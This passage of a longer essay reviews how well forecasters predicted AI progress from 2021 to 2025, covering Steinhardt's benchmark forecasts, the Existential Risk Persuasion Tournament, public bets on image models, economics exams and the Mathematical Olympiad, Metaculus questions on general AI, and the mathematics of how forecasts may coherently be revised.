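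Steinhardt also allowed for a year with neither a record-setting language model nor a large project on mathematics. Record-setting language models had been appearing at about 1.7 a year, which gives an 18% chance of none in a given year. He estimated 1.1 large mathematics projects a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. If the two were independent, the chance of having neither would be about 6%. He used 12%, because a slow year for one would probably be slow for the other and because the developers of a new model might not test it on MATH.

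His final forecast for MATH was:

| Percentile | 10th | 33rd | 50th | 80th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score by June 2023 | 55% | 66% | 73% | 84% | 90% |

He raised the median from 71%, his own estimate, to 73% because he saw that the Metaculus forecast was 74%.

His MMLU forecast used a simple observation. Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, but Minerva did much better on science and mathematics, which make up 19 of the 57 subjects. A model with the strengths of both would gain:

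(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 ≈ 6.7 points

That would bring the score to 74.2% without any new ideas, and he expected scaling and other improvements to add more. His final median forecast was 82%, with a one-in-four chance of a score above 89%.

| | Hypermind's median | Steinhardt's median | Actual score, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64.1% | 73% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 82% | 86.4% |

In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. He had slightly overestimated the MATH result and slightly underestimated the MMLU result, and neither was a surprise. Two results can't establish that he was well calibrated, because a forecaster whose distributions were far too wide would also see most results land near the middle.

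The second year was easier to forecast than the first because forecasters now knew about Minerva and chain of thought. Hypermind's forecast of 64.1% for MATH was also reasonable, and the result fell within its range. But its median for MMLU was lower than the 74.2% obtained by combining two existing models, and GPT-4 scored far outside the range Hypermind's forecasters considered likely.

### What counts as a result

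Steinhardt was both a forecaster and the judge of ambiguous cases on MATH, which he admitted was not ideal. The rules allowed any training that didn't use the test set. He therefore excluded the 78.2% that OpenAI had reached with process supervision, because the reward model had learned from problems in the test set, and counted the 69.6% from majority voting instead. Both figures were well within his forecast distribution, so his decision didn't affect how good the forecast looks.

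A potentially more important dispute concerned an August 2023 paper that reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. One reader argued that this shouldn't count, because the original competitions ban calculators and a program can solve some problems by trying a thousand numbers until one works. Another found nothing in the wording of the Metaculus question that excluded it. The gap between 69.6% and 84.3% is nearly as large as the whole gain of the previous year, so a forecaster for 2024 needed to predict how the judge would decide as well as how much the models would improve.

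### Was he right for the right reasons?

Steinhardt had published the reasons for his forecasts, so he could check both the reasons and the forecasts. The record score on MATH had risen by 19.3 points. The table compares his estimate of how much each source contributed to the gain with what he had expected, in percentage points.

| Source of improvement | Expected in 2022 | Estimated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
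| Better balance of model size and text | 4, if anyone paid for it | 4 |
| Larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More general training text | not considered | 2 |
| Better chain of thought | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| More mathematical training | about 5 | −1 |
| Better selection than majority voting | 8, possibly 25 | none that counted |

He had named most of the right factors, but some of his errors cancelled each other out. GPT-4's extra mathematical training used only 1.5 billion tokens, compared with 26 billion for Minerva, so a source of improvement he had counted on probably contributed nothing. He had also forgotten that a larger model is usually trained on more text.

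Steinhardt had expected chain of thought to raise scores mainly through better prompts. OpenAI instead had GPT-4 write solutions to training problems, kept those with the right final answer, and trained the model on them. OpenAI only wanted to teach the model to put each step on its own line, but Steinhardt thinks the training also made it more accurate. In an experiment he cites, a similar technique raised a model's score on GSM8K from 74% to 82%.

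The right-hand column is largely guesswork, because OpenAI hasn't published enough about GPT-4 for anyone outside the company to separate the effects of size, text and training. The estimates add up to 18 points, while the actual gain was 19.3. The exercise was more useful to Steinhardt for finding what he had left out than for confirming the rest. He concluded that forecasters should leave room for improvements that aren't on their list and remember that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects.

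His reasoning about MMLU was more accurate. He had predicted that most of the gain would come from general scaling, and GPT-4 set the record with five examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. He had also expected some help from chain of thought, which OpenAI didn't use for that result.

### Ranking the forecasters

Steinhardt also compared his forecasts with those of AI experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting study held in 2022. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on scored questions. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus first, slightly ahead of himself, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind.

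The tournament's questions were about 2024 and 2030, so he couldn't yet score the forecasts in the summer of 2023. He used the latest Metaculus forecast for 2024 in place of the result. From it, he calculated the probability that the score would exceed each group's 95th percentile. This probability should be about 5% for a well-calibrated group.

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
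| AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | no forecast reported |

Steinhardt's median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80.7%, close to the experts' 80%, but his 95th percentile was higher, at 97.5% compared with 95%. He attributes the higher figure to practice, since people new to forecasting usually make their intervals too narrow.

Scoring one forecast against another is a weak test, especially when the forecast used as the standard is also ranked first. The ranking puts the experts above the superforecasters, which the tournament's actual results later confirmed. The order at the top is less informative, because Steinhardt had adjusted his MATH forecast towards Metaculus', so the two were not independent, and they differed by only about a point. *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (Metaculus, 2022) also opened on 4 July 2022, four days after Minerva's release,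 so Metaculus was never tested on the first-year result that Hypermind got wrong.

Hypermind's last place may be partly due to its users and its interface. Someone who took part in both competitions thought Hypermind's users were less well informed, and recalled that the interface displayed the current record, which may have kept some forecasts close to it. They also wondered whether the 2022 figures included forecasts from 2021 that nobody had updated. Several accounts call the Hypermind participants superforecasters, but the contest seems to have been open to anyone who signed up, so its poor result is weaker evidence about superforecasters than the tournament is.

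In the tournament's opening stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above the record Minerva had already set. They raised it later, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress. The experts' early forecasts were much higher, but that may only be because they had heard about Minerva sooner.

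After the first year, Steinhardt thought experts were worse than generalist forecasters at predicting AI progress, but the tournament changed his mind. He suspects that the experts he talked to in 2021 were giving casual opinions, while those in the tournament took more care because they had to write down numbers and had a little money at stake. Experts who agree to enter a tournament may also be better forecasters than those who don't.

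### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). The questions covered the dangers of AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and some of the answers won't be known until 2030 or much later.

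*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged the groups, and everyone debated again and revised their individual forecasts. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and arguments that helped others become more accurate. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, so lack of effort is a much less likely explanation for their errors than for those on Hypermind.

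By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI. QuALITY is a multiple-choice test of how well a model understands long texts.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
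| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated progress on all four benchmark questions. The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios makes the full set of results about 65 times more likely under the experts' forecasts. This figure exaggerates the experts' advantage because the same few language models drove all four results, so anyone who correctly predicted the models' general progress would have done well on every question.

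The Olympiad was the biggest surprise for both groups. It is also a different kind of test, since forecasters had to say in which year AI would first win gold, and a near miss in 2025 would have counted as nothing. The result depended partly on luck, because the difficulty of the problems varies from year to year. But luck of that kind can hardly move a forecast from 2.3% to something reasonable. At that probability, the superforecasters were saying that such an early gold would happen about once in 43 similar cases. (Christiano and Yudkowsky had a public bet on the same achievement.)

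### Experts and superforecasters across all questions

The experts' advantage disappeared when the Forecasting Research Institute looked at all 38 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The difference between the best and worst groups of participants was not statistically significant, at 0.18 standard deviations, or about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles.

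Climate technology helps to explain this. On two questions about 2024, the experts were further from the truth:

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air per year, in million tonnes | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' in AI but less accurate in climate technology. The experts may have done better on AI because they knew more about it, or because specialists are generally optimistic about their own fields and AI happened to progress quickly in these years. Four related AI outcomes aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

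The Institute compared the participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one predicting that every quantity would stay the same and the other extending its current trend. On average, individual forecasters did worse than both rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. The participants were still far more accurate than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

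The simple rules succeeded in large part because of the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. On MATH, by contrast, a forecast of no change after Minerva would have given 50.3%, but OpenAI reached 69.6% within a year. "Extending the trend" can also mean several things. In Steinhardt's 2022 forecast, continuing the full pace of progress gave 85% for June 2023, while slowing it by 40% gave 71%, and he chose between them by judgement.

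Discussion did not always help either. According to Planned Obsolescence, the tournament's experts and superforecasters both ended up predicting that the most expensive AI training run in 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. The experts had started much higher and came down after talking to the superforecasters, who moved up only a little. Cotra thought a single run would probably cost over $1 billion by 2025. If she was even roughly right, the discussion made the experts' forecasts worse. A reader of her post suspected that superforecasters defer to one another too much, but a single question can't show that.

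### Short-run accuracy and long-run opinions

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the near-term questions and their estimates of long-run risk, and none was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped that the near-term questions would show whose opinions on the long-term risks to trust, but the most accurate forecasters did not agree about the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. Agreement among them would have been a reason to take their estimate more seriously.

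*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. It treats the accuracy of different kinds of forecasters as an important guide to whose longer-range forecasts deserve more weight. Tournaments are a sensible way to improve short-range forecasts, but the case for using them to weight longer-range ones is weaker. The only large study to test for a link between short-range accuracy and forecasts of long-run risk found none, though most of its 38 questions were not about AI, so it could have missed a link specific to AI. One of the questions for 2030 asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

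Epoch AI's survey *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as those who expected it later. People can predict benchmark scores well and still disagree about how much the scores matter.

The 421 people in that survey predicted benchmark results much better than the Hypermind crowd had in 2021:

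| Benchmark | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |

They were an unusual sample, since most came through a newsletter and social media posts about AI progress, and half expected human-level AI by 2030. Like the second-year forecasters in Steinhardt's experiment, they made their predictions after a large advance, as o3 had just raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. They did worse at forecasting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

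Cotra, who came third in that survey, revisits her January 2026 predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). By early March, her forecast of how long a software task AI could complete already looked clearly too low. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She later decided that this prediction had failed too, but on closer inspection found the case more ambiguous.

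## Public bets and prediction platforms

Cotra judged her own predictions, so she could change her mind about whether one had failed. People who bet on a forecast have to agree beforehand on what counts as success, the deadline, and preferably who settles disputes. One of them then loses in public, which not everyone is willing to risk. Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, recalls offering to bet Elon Musk $100,000 after Musk said that AGI would more likely than not arrive by 2029. Colleagues who agreed with Marcus raised the offer to $500,000 within hours, but Musk didn't accept.

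An even-odds bet shows only that one bettor puts the chance above 50% and the other puts it below. It is more informative when both also publish their reasons or probabilities, as they did in the three bets below.

### Images: a fox wearing lipstick

In June 2022, Scott Alexander wrote that a few months of research would probably fix a common kind of error in the image model DALL-E 2. The model could draw almost any object but often got the relations between objects wrong. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing ability compositionality, which means working out what a whole sentence describes from its words and how they fit together. A reader called Vitor disagreed with Alexander's forecast, and they bet $100.

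On 1 June 2025, they would give the best available image model five prompts and have it draw ten pictures for each. A prompt counted as solved if at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. Alexander needed three of the five solved to win, and Branwen would settle any dispute. The table shows the results for each prompt over the three years.

| Prompt | Imagen, September 2022 (Alexander's verdict) | Imagen, September 2022 (Surge AI's verdict) | DALL-E 3, January 2024 (Surge AI) | Imagen 3, December 2024 (Alexander) | GPT-4o, June 2025 (Alexander and Branwen) |
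|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: a woman in a library, on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick | no | no | no | no | yes |
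| Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Solved | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

In *My Bet*, Alexander extrapolated from the progress of language models. He took nine prompts that Marcus had used in 2020 to show what GPT-2 couldn't do and gave them to the latest version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. Of six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, the newer version solved about four and a half. He expected similar progress with pictures, though he allowed that Marcus might still be right about some deeper kind of intelligence.

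Vitor thought that DALL-E 2's mistakes showed that it lacked an internal model of the world, and that fixing them might be as hard as building human-level AI. He also reminded Alexander that an earlier prediction, of language models with 100 trillion parameters by about 2022, had been far too high.

Marcus, who was not part of the bet, had the longest-standing argument for expecting scaling to fail. Critics of neural networks had argued for 35 years that such systems learn which things tend to occur together without learning how sentence structure determines meaning. If so, a larger network would handle common combinations better but still fail on unusual ones. Marcus cited Winoground, a test in which a model must match two captions to two pictures. The captions use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants".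 None of the models tested did much better than chance, while people scored about 90%.

One reader of Marcus's essay offered a less fundamental explanation. DALL-E had learned to match captions with pictures, and a model can usually do that by treating the caption as a list of words. Among thousands of pictures, very few contain a man, a cat and a top hat, so those words are usually enough to identify the right picture, whoever is wearing the hat. Google's Imagen instead used a language model trained on a lot of ordinary text, where word order matters much more. On this account, the weakness came from DALL-E's training, and developers could fix it without a new kind of AI.

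### Three months or three years?

In September 2022, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Imagen had solved three prompts. Google had presented Imagen in May, so he thought a good enough model had probably existed before he made the bet.

Readers objected that Alexander was marking too generously. Imagen would not generate pictures of people, so he had replaced them with robots in the prompts. This may have made the cat prompt easier, because robots rarely wear top hats in pictures, so the model was less likely to put the hat on the robot instead of the cat. The supposed farmer was a robot in a small hat, but Alexander argued that the switch to robots had made the farmer prompt harder.

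Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings of AI output, asked ten people to judge each picture. Nine of the ten accepted the best cat picture, but they split evenly over the best llama picture, which had something like a globe near the llama's back end. Nobody thought the robot looked like a farmer or was standing in a cathedral. After these ratings, Alexander withdrew his claim and waited.

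Marcus objected to the test itself. Five prompts are too few to establish a general ability, and Alexander had tried several models and reported success for the best of them. Counting the best of ten pictures also made the task much easier. Suppose a model gets one picture in ten right, whatever the prompt. Its chance of at least one correct picture in ten tries is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

A model that fails on nine images out of ten would probably have won the bet for Alexander. With ten images per prompt, it would solve three or more of the five prompts about 77% of the time, if the prompts are independent.

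Vitor agreed that the terms were too generous, and said he had noticed this soon after accepting them. But he thought Marcus had misunderstood the purpose of the bet. Vitor believed that even if a bet can't settle a scientific question, it helps people state their intuitions as claims that can turn out false, and makes it harder to change the criteria later.

Forecasters also misjudged how soon Alexander would win. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 people gave a combined 90% chance that a model would satisfy Surge AI's founder, Edwin Chen, by the end of 2023. Users of other prediction markets gave 62%. DALL-E 3 fell one prompt short, and some of those who had bet on it blamed Chen. A year later, the post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* awarded Imagen 3 four prompts out of five, but Alexander gave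 it three.

GPT-4o made such disputes unnecessary. Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that it solved all five prompts on the first try. Branwen agreed, though he had to allow for a yellowish tint to count the basketball as red. Since GPT-4o didn't need ten attempts, the generous terms didn't affect the result.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that image models had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. He asked GPT-4o for a row of five figures that included a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander had found one himself, in an image of a fox that was supposed to hold a basketball, read a newspaper and carry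 a raven.

Memorisation doesn't explain everything, because Marcus also reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a prompt of his own, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. Image models had clearly become better at combining objects in general, up to some number of details. Vitor was wrong that this would take something close to human-level AI. Alexander was right that the models would improve, but he had expected them to solve the problem within months, and by strict marking it took more than two years.

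Some disagreements don't lead to bets because both sides expect the same result. In 2022 Marcus offered to bet that he and Ernest Davis would find many reasoning failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he also expected them to find many. They disagreed about whether the next model would fix those failures, and about what it would mean if it did.

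### Language: Bryan Caplan's economics exams

Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, had a record of winning his public bets. His colleague Alex Tabarrok told him that AI could already beat most of their students in economics, so in January 2023 Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest labour economics midterm. He writes in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* that he had expected a C−, the grade he gives students who repeat slogans without understanding much, but ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100.

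Caplan, in *AI Bet!*, argued from base rates. By his estimate, at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver, and he saw no strong reason to treat AI as an exception. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, disagreed, and they agreed on these terms:

- By 30 January 2029, Caplan gives his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, with one attempt at each.
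- Caplan grades the answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five exams, and otherwise loses $500, which he paid in advance.
- Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, or another economist both accept, who can replace an unfair exam with an earlier one. If they exclude more than four, the bet is off.

GPT-4 came out in March, and a reader used it to retake the midterm on which ChatGPT had got a D. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave GPT-4's answers 73 out of 100, which was above the 60 needed for an A and would have been the fourth-highest score in the class.

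GPT-4 earned full marks on two questions about what particular authors had argued, and 53 of 80 points on the other six. One of those six was about a government that starts to license car mechanics without improving the quality of their work. Licensing reduces the number of mechanics while demand stays at least as high, so their wages must rise, but GPT-4 answered that they might not and got 3 out of 10. Without the two questions about authors, it would still have scored 66%, an A.

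Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B three years later, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. His earlier expectation can be turned into a probability. If each of six exams has a 50% chance of an A, the chance of five or more is:

(6 + 1) / 2⁶ ≈ 11%

After GPT-4's result, he refused to concede but put his chance of winning at 10 to 15%. One exam had raised his implied probability that AI would pass from about 11% to between 85% and 90% in less than three months, a much larger change than most of the researchers in this period reported.

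Caplan at first suspected that GPT-4 had seen his blog post, which included the answers, though friends assured him that it had not. In April he gave it another exam, and it scored 74, well above the 50 needed for an A (Caplan, 2023, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*). Caplan knew that he was grading an AI, but he stood to lose money and reputation by giving it high marks, which makes his A grades more believable.

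*GPT-4 Fails Economics*, by an economist at the University of Rochester, reports that GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90 on questions from his second-year course. The older ChatGPT had scored zero. GPT-4's ability to pass Caplan's exams in 2023 was therefore weak evidence that it could pass economics exams in general.

One reader pointed out that, if Caplan's base rate is correct, someone who predicts that every new technology will disappoint will be right at least 95% of the time but will miss every technology that transforms the world until everyone else has noticed it. A base rate is a good starting point, but a forecaster also needs to decide what evidence would justify departing from it, which for Caplan was an AI earning an A.

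The bet's deadline is still more than two years away. An undated copy of Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* shows play-money traders giving Caplan a 7% chance of winning. The page is mainly about another bet, in which Barnett took the cautious side. He and Tamay Besiroglu bet that AI would be slow to reach a list of milestones, including scoring above 80% on every subject in MMLU. One of them later admitted that his timelines had been too long. He also hadn't noticed that extending the trends would have shown they were likely to lose.

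### Reasoning: gold at the Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had long disagreed about how AI would advance. Christiano expected fairly steady progress along existing trends, while Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps were more likely. They looked for a near-term event on which their forecasts differed, and chose an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

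*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave an AI a probability of under 8% of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while Yudkowsky gave it over 16%. Christiano had started below 4% but raised his estimate after looking at past problems and the scores needed for medals. They could have bet money at odds between their two estimates. At 12%, for example, Yudkowsky would have paid $12 if AI failed and received $88 if it succeeded, and each would have expected to gain $4. They bet for credit instead of money.

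Christiano said that Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit if he won. A bit is a factor of two, and Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had:

gold: 16% / 8% = 2, or 1 bit to Yudkowsky

no gold: 92% / 84% ≈ 1.1, or about 0.13 bits to Christiano

If AI had failed to win gold, readers would have learned almost nothing about whose view was better. One reader suggested betting on a lower rank in the competition, which Yudkowsky might think likely and Christiano unlikely. But someone who expects progress to jump may not know where it will stop along the way, so they could think gold is likely without thinking a result just short of gold is likely.

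In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both reported gold-level results. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Yudkowsky had said only that the chance was at least 16%, but this was closer than Christiano's 8%, which was almost the same as the experts' figure in the 2022 tournament.

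The result depends on which version of the terms applies. The original challenge required developers to release the AI as open source before the first day of the Olympiad. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and based his probability on whether the technical capability would exist. OpenAI's model would have failed the original condition. A comment on a Redwood Research post quotes OpenAI as saying it didn't plan to release a model that strong for many months. The bettor in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* avoided the problem by dropping the open-source condition and naming a judge.

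The deadline was also unclear. On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that the two had at different times said "by the end of 2025" and "before the 2025 IMO". He wanted the bet to cover an AI that could win gold and was built before the competition. The difference mostly didn't matter because an AI succeeded in July, but a success in November would have caused a real dispute.

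Christiano gave a separate 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. He counted the sixth problem as the hardest, with exceptions for some combinations of topics. Readers of his post pointed out that problems people find hard may be easy for machines. One thought AI was more likely to solve the "hardest" problem than to win gold, and Christiano conceded that this might be right. In 2025, both systems reached gold without solving the sixth problem.

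Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That would move his odds from 1:3 to 2:3, which implies that he considered the medal twice as likely if transformative AI comes by 2040 as if it doesn't. Few other forecasters of the period said beforehand how a result would change their timelines. Readers can use his figures to check whether a later revision is out of proportion to the evidence.

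### Metaculus and general AI

Metaculus lets anyone forecast a date for general AI and revise it at any time, so its community forecast can change within days of a new model's release. The site has had two such questions since 2020, both with demanding and rather odd criteria.

| Question | What a single system must do |
|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" | Pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person; work out what pronouns refer to in tricky sentences; do well on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam; learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play |
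| "First general AI system" | Pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to catch it out; score highly on MMLU; solve programming problems of job-interview standard; assemble a complicated model car from instructions |

The community's dates for both moved sharply earlier in spring 2022, when Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato appeared within two months. They moved earlier again in early 2023, after ChatGPT's release and around GPT-4's. Since then they have sometimes moved later as well as earlier, as many people's timelines did during 2025.

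The first fall is more interesting because the conference researchers surveyed that summer had not changed their forecast date for HLMI. People who choose to forecast AI probably follow AI news more closely than a typical survey respondent.

Part of any change in the median forecast may come from changes in who is forecasting. If 100 people forecast 2045 and 101 newcomers then forecast 2032, the median drops by thirteen years even though nobody has changed their mind. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which reduces the effect of old forecasts but increases the influence of whoever is active that month. After ChatGPT's release, those people probably included many who had come because AI was in the news.

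The criteria also differ from what most people mean by general AI. A language model could transform office work without learning *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the "weakly general" question would stay open until someone built a system that did everything on the list. A late date may therefore mean only that forecasters expect nobody to try to build such a system sooner. The other question depends partly on robotics because it includes the model car task, and robotics has progressed more slowly than language.

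Forecasters have little to gain from accuracy on questions like these. A site can't score their forecasts properly until the event happens or the question closes, which may take decades. Even shorter-term questions can be slow to settle. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* covers 111 questions commissioned in 2019, with horizons from six months to over six years, and only 69 had a clear answer by June 2023. Cash prizes would be a weak incentive over such long periods, since at 5% interest $100 due in twenty years is worth about $38 today. A user can also leave a careless date in place for years with almost no penalty, whereas Caplan had to report an A within three months of taking Barnett's money.

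## What the revisions show about forecast reliability

Most people who revised a forecast of AI progress between 2020 and 2023 moved it earlier, whether they were researchers, survey respondents or bettors. If forecasts keep moving in one direction, a forecaster could make the next few revisions now and be right sooner, but only if people can tell in advance which way they will revise. There are limits on how far anyone can consistently expect to do that.

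### How far a forecaster can expect to move

A coherent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, each weighted by how likely they are to hold it. For example, a forecaster who expects their probability next year to average 30% has no good reason to say 20% now.

The direction of a revision can be predictable, though people often assume it can't be. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open a newspaper that will settle the matter. They can be 99% sure that their probability is about to rise. But it will rise by only one point, and the 1% chance of a 99-point fall balances the likely rise.

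The rule does limit how large a rise anyone can expect. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and wonders how likely they are ever to reach 30%. In the cases where they do, the event should go on to happen 30% of the time. Those cases alone can't make the event more likely than the 20% they started with, so:

(chance of ever reaching 30%) × 30% ≤ 20%

chance of ever reaching 30% ≤ 2/3

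By the same reasoning, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. We can apply this to three revisions of the period:

| Forecaster | Event | Earlier probability | Later probability | Highest chance of such a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan | AGI by 2035 | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Cotra | Transformative AI by 2036 | 15% | 35% | 43% |
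| Caplan | AI passes his exams by 2029 | 11% | at least 85% | 13% |

Irpan and Cotra changed their forecasts by amounts that would be fairly common for a coherent forecaster. Caplan's jump is more suspicious, and his first figure was probably too low even given what he knew at the time. Still, a coherent forecaster would have a one-in-eight chance of making a jump that large, so the jump doesn't prove that his first figure was too low.

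Carlsmith found that his own 2021 forecast didn't match what he expected to believe later. He had given a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by 2070, and a 5% chance that AI would escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe by then. These figures implied about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI existed (5% divided by 65%). He realised that he would be much more frightened than that once it did exist, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. He thinks many people make the same mistake about new models. They already expect the next one to be impressive, yet they change their minds when they see it. He also warns against keeping a bad estimate just to look consistent.

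A reader of the essay used the same rule to judge forecasters who go back and forth. A fall from 30% to 20% is at most 7/8 likely, because the chance of the event *not* happening rises from 70% to 80%. A rise from 20% to 30% and back is therefore at most 7/12 likely, and the chance of ten such cycles in a row is less than half a percent. A single reversal is unremarkable, but a forecaster who expects to waver every few weeks is doing something wrong.

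### Why median dates drift later

The rule covers probabilities but not median dates, because a median is not an average. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that AGI arrives in 2030 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2100, and expects next year's research to show which date is right. The median is now 2030, and next year it will either stay there or move to 2100. Any change will therefore be to a later date, even though the forecaster has made no error.

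Medians also move later simply because time passes. Take a forecaster who in 2020 gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving in each of the next fifty years, and who learns nothing in the following decade except that it hasn't arrived:

| | In 2020 | In 2030, without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2045 | 50% | 37.5% |
| Median date | 2045 | 2050 |

The probability obeys the rule. In 2020 there was a 20% chance that AGI would arrive before 2030, which would have taken the figure to 100%:

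20% × 100% + 80% × 37.5% = 50%

But nobody publishes a median date for AGI once AGI exists, so the medians that readers can compare all come from the other 80% of cases, in which the date moves half a year later every year. The date moves faster under other assumptions. For example, if AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, the median is always about 13.5 years away, so it moves a full year later every year.

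The spread of a forecast can change too. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, says that a year of new data should on average make its forecasters less uncertain. But if AI starts to look further off, they may become more uncertain, because the same probability then covers more years and they expect computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in those later years.

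Keeping the same date therefore amounts to moving it earlier. The surveyed researchers' date for HLMI stayed near 2060 from 2016 to 2022, while a forecaster like the one in the table would have moved it later by three years. Without the new models, forecasters who moved their dates earlier after 2022 would have been expected to move them later, so the published shifts slightly understate the models' effect.

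### From past underestimates to earlier dates

The argument for moving today's forecasts earlier has four premises:

1. Past forecasts of AI progress were mostly too slow.
2. They were too slow because of a lasting habit, such as excessive caution.
3. Forecasters still have this habit.
4. It affects dates for AGI as well as predictions of test scores.

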